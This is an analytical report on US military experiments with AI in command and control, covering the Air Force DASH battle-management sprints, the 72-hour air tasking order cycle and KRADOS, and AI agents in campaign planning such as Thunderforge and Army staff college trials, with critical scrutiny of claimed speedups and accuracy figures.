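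Each service is building its own part of CJADC2. III Armored Corps is the first unit to replace an older network with the Army's new command system under a single fielding process, according to Lawrence. MeriTalk reported that the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Army requested $3.3 billion for the system for 2026, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that it still lacked the schedule and cost information to support expansion on that scale. The U.S. Air Force took a portable command kit, Tactical Operations Center-Light, to a large multinational exercise in the Pacific in 2025. In 2026 the services had working pieces of CJADC2, but not the single network originally planned.

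### How DASH tests a decision

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force team responsible for the service's part of CJADC2 runs the experiments in Las Vegas with the 805th Combat Training Squadron. The human participants are mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. GAO describes battle management as a subset of command and control in which people manage activities based on commands they have already received. More senior people have already chosen the campaign's goals and the limits on force.

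The Air Force's Transformational Model divides the command process into 52 separate choices. Each of the 2025 experiments covered one of these choices. Over two weeks, software teams wrote tools for it, often sitting next to the battle managers and correcting the code in response to their complaints. Crews worked first without the tools and then with them, and the Air Force compared their speed and the number and quality of their solutions. All the work was unclassified so that companies could take part without months of security checks.

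American and Canadian personnel took part in the April 2025 round, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The problems ranged from striking a target to refueling friendly planes. The Air Force said that with the tools, crews made decisions seven times faster, handled twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the project's head said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

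The crew worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. To separate the effect of practice from that of AI, half the crews would have to use AI first.

### DASH-2 and the 400-fold figure

The July 2025 experiment focused on "match effectors", the choice of the best available weapon for a target already identified. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for this and tested them in 45-minute simulations of an air attack. The crew could also call on Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. When a task appeared, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it.

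Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a complicated task may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence plane in support and a data link between them. Finding and matching all of these by hand is difficult and slow.

Two months later Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people using traditional methods had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided each time by the number of plans to get a 400-fold difference.

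| Measure | People | AI tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole set | 960 s | 8 s | 120 |
| Plans in the set | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Time per plan | 320 s | 0.8 s | 400 |

The 400-fold figure is arithmetically correct, but it multiplies a 120-fold drop in waiting time by the increase from three plans to ten. A commander waiting for options would notice the 120-fold drop, while the seven extra plans are useful only if somebody has time to read them.

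Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the machines had made recommendations 16 times faster. One of the airmen put the time without AI at about ten minutes, which would make the time with AI 37.5 seconds. Claude's figure of 16 minutes would make it one minute. Both are several times longer than the eight seconds the software needed, so Ohlund may have included the time people spent reading the list and choosing. He may also have been averaging over slower tools. The published accounts do not give the start and end points of the timing.

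### Whether the plans were any good

The official and press accounts of DASH-2 seem to disagree about the software's accuracy. Henley's Air Force article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described it as "on par with human performance". But Claude told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He said the mistakes were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather.

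Both accounts can be true, because they use different standards. The official article compares the software's errors with people's errors, while Claude was asking whether a plan would work. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a tool gets about three plans in ten wrong. Even if a human crew had the same error rate, plans from either would need checking before they were sent out. The accounts give no human error rate for this round, so the software and the crews can be compared only loosely.

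At the same error rate, more solutions also mean more work for the person checking them. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be faulty, and spotting the faults would take expertise.

Suppose a planner needs two minutes to check a plan properly. Checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human crew took to write three. If the planner checks only the top three, the whole process takes about six minutes, which is 2.6 times as fast as the human crew. How well this works depends on the ranking, and the published results do not show how often the top-ranked plan was valid. A planner who skips the check keeps the full 120-fold gain but risks automation bias.

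Claude blamed the errors mainly on the two-week deadline, which left too little time for all the checks, and said that real development would take longer. He still expected to need people for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable and to make the decision.

### DASH-3

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced better results. Seven software teams worked with battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. This time the tools had to plan full courses of action, with supporting forces, fuel, routes and timing as well as the weapon. For a bomber, that might mean several possible routes to the target, each with its own tankers, cyber support and attacks on air defenses. Other problems included moving aircraft off a damaged base and protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift.

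Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant output).

The same article says the tools were "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two minutes, so reaching "under one minute" requires a cut of about 95 percent or more. These figures make the tools between ten and twenty times faster, or somewhat more, which is far below 120 times. The plans had more parts, and the two rounds may not have timed the same steps.

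Ohlund warned against reading too much into the human score. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he said the organizers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them an hour. Most knew air operations but not ships or satellites. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. Experienced staff working on familiar problems would surely have scored higher than 48 percent.

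The comparison also favored the software in other ways. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes typical human work. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. Before the test, the company behind the best tool adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use, and the minute does not include this work. The simulation also included little weather, and organizers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. This matters because Claude's example of an error in the previous round involved weather.

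Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of success. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. Crews in a war would also be tired, hurried and faced with unfamiliar problems. The tools were built for a short experiment, so better ones should follow.

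A larger reservation is that the tools took over only one step of the decision. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for one to zero would make the whole process only about 8 percent faster. If generating the options took half the total time, the process could become at most twice as fast. The other steps could get software too, but Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

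The crew still had to turn the list of options into a finished plan and settle on it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. The problems in DASH were also tactical, each involving a particular strike, signal or ship. A campaign staff also uses the term "course of action" for plans that may cover weeks and a whole theater, but DASH did not test plans of that kind.

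### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH (the M is for "Multi-Decision"), that joined three of these functions. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel worked in the crews for the first time.

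The gain was smaller than in any earlier round. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before and could now finish five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. If the software needed only seconds or a minute, as before, people spent most of those ten minutes reading, correcting and choosing, and faster software would save little time. Sochia's figure is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in July, the Air Force was still analyzing the data and had given no accuracy figures.

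Ohlund also noted that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack. The battle manager prepares options for a general who does, and Ohlund wants software to give that general the best possible options sooner. None of these times includes the general's decision. That decision may add little time to an attack that uses only the crew's own aircraft, but it could easily take longer than the ten minutes of preparation if the attack needs another command's satellites or cyber weapons.

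In another DASH round in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action, according to Henley's official U.S. Air Force account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The organizers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, so a plan that was lawful when the software proposed it might no longer be lawful when the crew chose it. The account gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people have to weigh trade-offs. Higher commanders face more of these problems, but solutions to them are harder to score because two competent judges may disagree about whether a plan is valid.

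## The 72-hour air tasking order

The DASH crews worked on single strikes and similar problems, but an air campaign may need hundreds of strikes a day, all drawing on the same pool of aircraft, tankers and radio frequencies. Staffs at air operations centers, of which the US Air Force has 21, allocate these resources. A center issues one air tasking order a day, and American doctrine allows 72 hours to prepare it. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and the Air Force kept it in the June 2024 edition of its manual for the centers.

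The military publishes a timetable for producing the air tasking order, so analysts can estimate how much time an AI system could save without having to build it first. Few other decisions at the operational level allow such an estimate.

### From guidance to takeoff

*Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cycle stage by stage. It counts the hours back from execution, when the order takes effect.

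| Hours before execution | Stage | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Guidance | Air operations directive |
| 60 to 36 | Target development and nomination | Prioritized target list |
| 48 to 18 | Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | Master air attack plan |
| 18 to 12 | Writing and sending the order | Air tasking order and two companion documents |
| 12 to 0 | Final preparation by the units | Armed aircraft and briefed crews |

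In the first 12 hours, strategy planners at the center turn the joint force commander's guidance into a directive to the air staff on what the day's flying should achieve. The cycle traditionally starts at the 72-hour mark, but the Air Force's chart starts at 108 hours, when one strategy team reviews long-term plans and another begins drafting guidance.

Over the next 24 hours, targeting staff develop and rank the candidates. The list locks 36 hours before execution. Staffs have recently done most of this work in Excel and PowerPoint. Classification rules and poor connections often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from yesterday's file, aircraft may bomb civilians or friendly troops.

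Planners begin matching weapons to targets 12 hours before the list locks. The choice depends on the target and the damage the commander wants, since closing a building for a week takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. Because nobody can know two days ahead exactly which jets will be fit to fly, each unit promises a set number of flights a day by a given type of aircraft with a general-purpose load. The planners assign targets to those flights, and the unit plans the details of each mission. If a target needs an unusual weapon, officers at the center and the unit have to work out a solution together.

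Another team then fits all the missions into one schedule, the master air attack plan, about 24 hours before execution. From 18 to 12 hours before execution, the production team turns the plan into orders. The team assigns every aircraft a call sign, frequencies, and a refueling time, tanker and amount of fuel. Companion documents contain special instructions and airspace rules. Units have the last 12 hours to brief crews and load weapons.

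With a new order every day and three days of preparation for each, a center has three orders in preparation while crews fly a fourth. Because the orders overlap, shortening the 72 hours would not by itself let an air force hit more targets in a day, but it would let it react sooner to events. A plane that takes off at the end of the execution day is following guidance from 96 hours earlier. If today's strike leaves a bridge standing, the bridge can't go on any order that takes effect in less than 36 hours, because those target lists have already locked.

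### Why one new target disturbs the rest

Suppose a commander wants to add a bunker to tomorrow's order. Planners take four fighters from another target, but ground crews have to replace their general-purpose bombs with ones that can break through concrete. The bunker is also farther away, so the fighters need more fuel. Their tanker can no longer supply a second group of aircraft, so planners bring in another tanker, which leaves a third mission short of fuel. The jamming plane meant to protect the original attack now has to be somewhere else an hour later than planned, and its new route may cross airspace reserved for artillery.

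Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that, except in the simplest cases, people can't work through such a chain in the time available. They think software could do it quickly and show planners a few workable options.

The chain exists because aircraft are scarce. If every base had spare tankers and jammers, planners could add the bunker without changing anything else. Colonel Frederick Coleman, who had commanded the operations center in Qatar, thinks that the smaller an air force gets, the more it needs someone to allocate its aircraft centrally. He made this argument on a panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The New Air Operations Center*.

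Coleman had tried the alternative in 2019, when his center told the air commanders in Afghanistan to plan their own missions and report them. They had two fighter squadrons, a tanker squadron, drones and transport planes, and faced no enemy air defenses. This worked well until the center needed the tankers for Iraq and Syria. When it also took away a fighter squadron, it had to cancel the orders. Units can plan without waiting for the center only as long as they have everything they need.

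### General Franks and dynamic targeting

The 72-hour cycle repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, in March and April 2003, as one of the CSET study's two authors saw firsthand. Franks wanted to hit a couple of dozen targets that the staff had already developed but that had just become urgent. He expected planners to replace less important targets with these in the order for the next day or the day after, but he had to wait three or four days.

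The cycle handles deliberate targeting, which means attacks on targets identified early enough for staffs to plan them in full. For targets that appear too late, air forces use a separate process called dynamic targeting. The center keeps a few aircraft on alert or on call and sends one when, for example, a mobile missile launcher comes out of hiding. This can take far less than 72 hours, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco stress that it can handle only a few targets. If 15 of 300 aircraft are on call, two dozen newly urgent targets would occupy them all, leaving none for the launcher.

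Neither process could handle Franks's targets, because there were too many for the alert aircraft and it was too late to put them through the full cycle. Even the time-critical targeting cell that Probasco later used as the benchmark for Maven Smart System could not solve this problem, because Franks was held up by aircraft already being committed elsewhere, not by difficulty finding targets.

An air force could respond faster by holding back more aircraft for dynamic targeting. Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) visited operations centers and interviewed their staffs for the research organization RAND. Their report, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, calls the 72-hour cycle "incongruent with the current digital world" and predicts that dynamic planning will come to outweigh deliberate planning. But aircraft on call still need tankers, and a plane that circles all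 day waiting for a target may return with its bombs unused. Unless the force gets more aircraft, holding more of them back means flying fewer planned strikes.

### Which stages AI could shorten

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to save the most time in three parts of the cycle. Their figures are estimates because the system they describe does not yet exist.

The CSET paper is most specific about allocation, the step in which planners fit all the missions into one schedule. Companies such as FedEx and UPS use algorithms every day to assign parcels to vehicles and to revise routes when an urgent parcel arrives. Similar software could produce an air schedule in minutes. With time for people to review and adjust it, the step might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force majors, but CSET compared it with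 the 2024 manual and found that the process and its timing had hardly changed.

They expect the same kind of speedup in target nomination that the XVIII Airborne Corps got from Maven Smart System, but they give no figure in hours. The corps' hundredfold gain was in staffing, so it is a weak guide to how many of these 24 hours AI would save. Writing the order would become almost automatic, and people would spend time only on review and approval.

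But they think AI is unlikely to choose weapons or plan each mission's tactics reliably, so software would only gather the information that experienced planners need. This view may be too cautious, since the best DASH tools did much of the same work well, although on simplified data.

The study proposes no time savings in the guidance stage because it counts that stage as mainly strategic planning, which is to be covered in another paper. It also proposes none in the units' last 12 hours.

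The comparison with parcels is limited because a delivery company wants every parcel to arrive and its vans don't come under fire. An air planner may have to decide whether hitting a radar today is worth the risk of losing two aircraft, or which of two targets should wait. An algorithm can optimize the schedule only after somebody has put a value on each target and each risk. Those values depend on the commander's judgment, and if the staff argues about them for six hours, computing the schedule in two minutes won't shorten that argument.

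Software might help more by allowing late changes than by shortening the whole cycle. If planners could safely add targets until 12 hours before execution instead of 36, a commander in Franks's position would wait a day less, even if the official timeline stayed at 72 hours. Late changes would still disrupt some units' preparations, and planners would have to postpone strikes on the targets whose aircraft they reassigned.

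### How short the cycle could become

The figures in this part are a calculation from the stage times in the CSET study's table. They are not the study's own forecast.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would accelerate steps that take up 60 of the 72 hours, but those steps span only 48. Their lengths add up to 60 hours, with 24 for target nomination, 30 for matching weapons and aircraft, and 6 for writing the order. The first two overlap by 12 hours, so the three run from hour 60 to hour 12. The other 24 hours are 12 for guidance and 12 for the units.

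In the speed-up formula, p is therefore 48/72, or two thirds, so the whole cycle can become at most three times faster. If the three stages became ten times faster, they would take 4.8 hours, and the cycle would last about 29 hours. With 60 hours instead of 48, the limit would be six times.

| Change | Length of cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 h | 1 |
| Allocation takes 3 hours instead of 12 to 18 | 57 to 63 h | 1.1 to 1.3 |
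| Writing the order also takes 1 hour instead of 6 | 52 to 58 h | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All three stages ten times faster | about 29 h | 2.5 |
| All three stages take no time | 24 h | 3 |

The second and third rows are closest to what the study predicts. Both are calculated by treating "a few hours" as three, allowing an hour to review the finished order, and subtracting every hour saved from the total. Even so, the cycle would last more than two days. Reaching 29 hours would require equally drastic cuts in the time spent nominating targets and choosing weapons, but the study gives no times for those steps.

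The result also depends on when the count starts. If it starts at the 108-hour mark on the Air Force's chart, 60 hours lie outside the three stages, so AI could make the process at most 1.8 times faster.

These ceilings hold only if guidance and final preparation take as long as they do now. Guidance might well take less time, because commanders who knew that a plan would take hours instead of days could decide later, and there is no physical reason the directive must take 12 hours. Air staffs have shortened the cycle before without AI. Colonel Alan Docauer of Air Combat Command told Coleman's panel that they did so around 2007 and 2008, during the American troop surge in Iraq, because the normal cycle was too slow for the ground commander's requests for air support. Docauer gave no figure for the shorter cycle, but his example shows that the 72 hours are partly a convention.

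### Why data is a bigger obstacle than software

In an example from the CSET study, a target requires four long-range missiles of one type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two F-35s that can carry two of the missiles each. The scheduling software also needs data on whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile. If that information is in a file at the squadron, somebody has to call and ask. If the schedule is built on the wrong assumption that they are qualified, it will look complete until the squadron reads it and finds that they can't fly the mission.

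A lot of the time spent on an order goes into coordination, according to Bill Torson, an architect at Kessel Run, the Air Force unit that writes software for the centers. He told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that this includes emails and hundreds of phone calls in which a liaison officer asks a wing how many planes are available now.

A working scheduler would need the condition of each aircraft, the qualifications of each crew member, the stock of each type of weapon at each base, and the location of fuel and tankers. This information exists, but squadrons and depots often treat it as their own administrative data and worry that outsiders will misread it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable but want the owners to help connect the data instead of withholding it.

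Writing the software would still be a large job, but the delivery companies have already shown that such software can work at this scale. They also keep a live record of every vehicle, warehouse and worker, which the Air Force lacks. In its summary of the study, CSET therefore calls data access the primary obstacle and wants the military to address it first.

The Pentagon has known about the problem since at least 2006, when its main defense review called for common data standards. Since then the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their units in near real time, but they have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, pilots' qualifications or spare parts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to list its data and open up access to it. Earlier orders of this kind had limited effect, so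 this one may not solve the problem.

Lingel and colleagues had found similar obstacles in 2020. The centers kept data of different classification levels on unconnected networks, relied heavily on Microsoft Office, and settled many questions in meetings of specialists. AI can now help with part of this, for instance by reading slides and untidy spreadsheets that older software could not use, though it can read only the data that the owners and the security rules allow it to access.

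The CSET study's other case, supplying ammunition to Army artillery, has the same weakness. Software could plan deliveries in minutes, but it would rely on the kind of late and inaccurate stock reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps dealt with in Scarlet Dragon.

A shared database would get rid of conflicting copies, but an error in one squadron's file could then spread to the whole plan, and automation bias would make officers less likely to catch it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see data move faster may expect difficult judgments to take less time.

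### KRADOS in Qatar

The Air Force has been trying for years to replace the Theater Battle Management Core System, the software behind the order. Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s, and the center for the Middle East began using it in 2000 or 2001. Coleman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* that a comma in the wrong place could crash the entire system.

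Its intended successor, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), links programs for planning tankers, fighters, bombers and airspace in an interface that looks like a website. A planner who schedules F-15s can immediately see which tankers are available for them. Breaking Defense (2021) reported in April that the Air Force had certified an early version and planned to replace the old system completely at about two dozen centers.

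The 609th Air Operations Center, at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, became the first to use KRADOS in real operations the next month. Volpe's *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally* reports that the center used the software to plan and execute the master air attack plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine called this the first operational use of KRADOS to build an air tasking order, but added that the software had not yet produced a specific order. On November 20, 2022, the center built and flew its orders without the old system for the first time, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT's 609th AOC shifts to user-focused software suite*.

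The clearest benefit so far is that the staff can work from anywhere, which matters because an enemy could destroy the center in Qatar with a few missiles. Coleman told the panel that planners had once issued the order from an apartment complex in Sumter, South Carolina. He also expected KRADOS to make the work faster and to need fewer people, though he rejected the idea that one person could someday write the order alone, because a commander would still need advice from a team of experts. The published accounts of the changeover do not include cycle times from before and after it.

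KRADOS has also spread slowly. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in *Air Operations Center* for fiscal year 2024 that the centers still relied mainly on an older set of software. The Air Force had not yet operationally tested the upgrade that includes KRADOS, and DOT&E did not have enough data to judge the upgrade's effectiveness. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that selected centers were using KRADOS, the only one of the newer planning tools they found that appeared to be working with live data in a center.

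### Newer planning projects

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, set out to shorten the cycle. According to Defense Daily's *AFRL Seeks Significant Reduction in Air Tasking Order Planning Time*, the laboratory's Fight Tonight program would combine AI with interactive gaming so that people and software could plan together. The laboratory was asking companies for ideas at the time and had no measured time savings to report.

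On February 18, 2026, Kessel Run announced a next-generation operations center that it wants to equip with AI "to accelerate decision-making" and software that combines data from many sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* reported a plan to award the contract in June 2027, shortly before the current maintenance contract ends. In May, Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) described the effort as still in its early stages, with the Air Force asking companies how the program might meet its goals and still undecided on how to buy it. Even if the February schedule holds, no center could use the new system before the second half of 2027.

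None of these projects has changed the 72-hour standard, even though the software it was built around has been replaced. KRADOS had been running in Qatar for a year and a half when the Air Force published the 2024 manual with the old timeline. Individual centers may work faster than the manual requires, as they did in Iraq.

### Fuel, tankers and bombs

Docauer warned the panel against assuming that the cycle could shrink to 12 hours. Even with a perfect plan, crews would still have to get fighters and tankers ready, move fuel and build bombs by attaching fuzes, fins and guidance kits to the bomb bodies. Flying also takes time, and Coleman put the trip from central Afghanistan to anywhere useful in the Gulf at four hours.

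Planning software can reduce some of this work. With data on which bombs a base has already assembled, it can choose targets that suit them and spare the ground crews a change of load. It could also alert a base earlier that a particular weapon will be needed. But it cannot add tankers or remove pilots' need for sleep between missions. Governments must also approve some targets before planners can put them on an order, as happened in Kosovo and Libya.

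Docauer sees more promise in orders that cover several days, backed by standing guidance that lets units keep flying when a new order doesn't arrive. This is a form of pre-delegation. A wing that already knows the commander's aims and limits can choose a new target in the morning and attack it that afternoon if it has the right aircraft and bombs. The arrangement needs no AI, but when two wings want the same tanker, they face the problem Coleman had in Afghanistan.

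## AI in campaign planning staffs

A daily air tasking order assigns aircraft to targets, but a commander and staff must first decide in the campaign plan what the bombing is for. They choose the goals, the order in which to pursue them and which goal gets the most forces. They also decide which risks to accept and what to leave undone.

The enemy in the missile battery example might have air defenses that threaten friendly aircraft and long-range missiles that threaten friendly ports. If the commander has enough aircraft to attack only one of these in the first week, attacking the air defenses leaves the ports exposed, but attacking the missiles probably means losing more aircraft.

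Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now draft many of the documents in a campaign plan. Several tests have found large gains in single steps of the planning process, but none timed a whole plan.

### Seven steps to a plan

US joint staffs plan in seven steps, and the Army's military decision-making process is very similar. Each step combines paperwork with choices.

| Step | Reading, drafting and comparing | Judgment and negotiation |
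|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | Collect orders, maps and intelligence | Get guidance from senior leaders |
| 2. Mission analysis | List tasks, facts, assumptions and limits | Agree on the problem and the acceptable risk |
| 3. Developing courses of action | Draft several outline plans | Choose the main effort in each |
| 4. Analysis and wargaming | Play out moves, track losses and supplies | Judge how the enemy would really react |
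| 5. Comparison | Score each option against set criteria | Decide how much each criterion counts |
| 6. Approval | Prepare the briefing | Choose an option and get consent from above |
| 7. Writing the plan | Write the plan and its annexes | Settle disputes over forces and timing |

Mission analysis involves the most reading. The staff reads the higher headquarters' order and lists every stated or implied task, then drafts a short mission statement for the commander to approve. In the wargame, officers play out a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and their own counteraction, and record what each side loses.

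Software can instantly total the scores when a staff compares options, but the commander has to judge how much each criterion should count, and that can change the result. Suppose one option scores 8 for tempo and 5 for supply, and another scores 5 and 7. The first wins by 13 to 12 if the criteria count equally, but the second wins by 19 to 18 if supply counts double.

How much AI can shorten planning depends on how much of the time goes to reading, drafting and comparing, which software can speed up, rather than to waiting for guidance and arguing with other commands. If a plan takes 60 days and the staff spends 40 of them on the first kind of work, software that did that work ten times faster would cut the total to 24 days. If the staff spends only 20 days on it and the other 40 waiting and arguing, the same software would cut the total to 42 days.

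### Thunderforge

The best-known attempt to speed up this process is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military. In March 2025 DIU chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to lead the work, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Microsoft supplies language models, and the weapons company Anduril supplies modeling and simulation software. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would run American campaigns in those regions. DIU told Defense One (2025) that the two commands would use the system for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment".

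Thunderforge consists of several AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks to reach a goal. Each reviews a war plan from the standpoint of a different military domain and points out weaknesses the planners may have missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. DIU also wants the agents to search military databases and run simulations. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in June 2025 during Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise in which the headquarters plays against a simulated enemy.

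The project was then still at an early stage. By July 2026, Scale AI was describing such systems in *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) as "already working in U.S. combatant commands", though it also called them pilots. The Pentagon has meanwhile started a broader effort called Agent Network, which its AI office says covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The only published time saving linked to Thunderforge comes from publicity for a Scale AI eBook. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, and that their work was as good or better. A controlled test is the right kind of evidence, but the publicity does not name the organization or give the number of teams, the size of the task or the tools used.

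The 36 percent figure also covers only mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps. Scale AI nevertheless advertises it, in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis took 30 percent of total planning time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the total by only about 11 percent.

In its brief *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI acknowledges that wargaming pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" and asks the Pentagon to require trials comparing staffs with and without AI agents. DIU may not be well placed to provide that evidence, since GAO found that it had not set goals and metrics for judging its own progress.

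### Why planning might compress

Even so, there is a good case that operational planning will become much faster. Most of the work in the table's middle column is text, lists and calculations, which language models handle well. In *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), Scale AI complains that planning cycles "take months to produce binders of static options". The company wants AI agents to draft courses of action, test them in simulations and revise them as the situation changes.

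Revising a plan quickly may matter more than producing the first draft quickly. If the enemy moves its missiles in the fourth week of planning and the staff needs two more weeks to update its options, the commander may receive plans for a situation that no longer exists. An article published by Harvard's Belfer Center gives adaptation as its main reason for trying AI agents in joint planning, noting that armies have often lost battles and even wars because they adapted too slowly.

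Wargames should speed up too. According to the same publicity that carried the 36 percent figure, specialists traditionally take weeks to build a scenario for a computer simulation, and agents can do it in hours. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) is automating much of the work of designing, setting up and running wargames. Once setup takes less time, a staff can play several courses of action against several enemy responses, where it might previously have had time for one.

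Faster drafting could also shorten the steps that depend on judgment, because commanders spend part of that time waiting for their staff to answer questions. A commander who asks what would happen if the force left the ports undefended for a week might get a revised plan the same afternoon instead of the following week.

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study by Jensen, concludes that small staffs with AI produce better options faster than today's large staffs.

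Scale AI acknowledges in *The Agentic Coalition* that "writing is rarely the central bottleneck in military operations". It considers it harder to make sense of events, update assumptions and turn decisions into coordinated action, and it expects agents to help with all three. The claim that AI will shorten campaign planning therefore depends on AI helping with these tasks as well as writing quickly.

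### Two tests at the Army's staff college

The most detailed published comparisons come from the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. In Weist and Kepley's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way while two others used AI agents. One agent listed tasks, limits and risks, a second analyzed the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined their work into a mission statement and criteria for comparing plans. A fourth agent wrote the briefing.

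The 14 students took about five hours. The pair took two, half of it spent setting up the agents. The AI-assisted pair was 2.5 times as fast and used less than one-seventeenth of the labor, 4 person-hours compared with 70. As with Maven Smart System in the XVIII Airborne Corps, the saving in staff was much larger than the known saving in time.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The AI briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because their instructions to the agents had gaps. The two hours do not include the time needed to add the missing material.

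The scoring was also biased in the other direction, because it treated the students' briefing as perfect. The agents could get no credit for doing better, even though Weist and Kepley found the agents' mission statements clearer than the students'. The agents ran on models of roughly GPT-4.1's ability, and current models would surely do better, including at drawing maps. But with only one team on each side, the test can't separate the effect of the software from the abilities of the people using it.

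The second test, on November 12, 2025, was closer to a campaign. Students planned for a four-star headquarters trying to reopen sea access in the Indo-Pacific against a powerful enemy. Williams, Joyce, Lavenski and colleagues report in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* that two groups of 16 played nine full turns with an AI agent in under three hours. Groups without it played one or two turns in the same time.

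Williams and colleagues call this a fivefold gain, but nine turns is their total for both AI-assisted groups, and they do not make clear whether the groups played together or separately. If they played separately, each completed four or five turns, which could be little more than twice as many as the best ordinary groups. Three students in the AI-assisted groups also co-wrote the article, so they were reporting on their own performance.

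The agent clearly helped with some of the work. In the sixth turn it found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. The officers also corrected the agent, for instance when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. They usually spent 60 to 90 seconds discussing each result, which ran to between 800 and 1,200 words. Reading that much takes three to five minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so the discussion could cover only a few points.

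The students used the speed to play more turns instead of finishing earlier, so the main benefit was a more thoroughly tested plan. They had already spent three days developing their courses of action. If those were eight-hour days, the whole exercise took about 27 hours, and even an instant wargame would have shortened it by only about a tenth.

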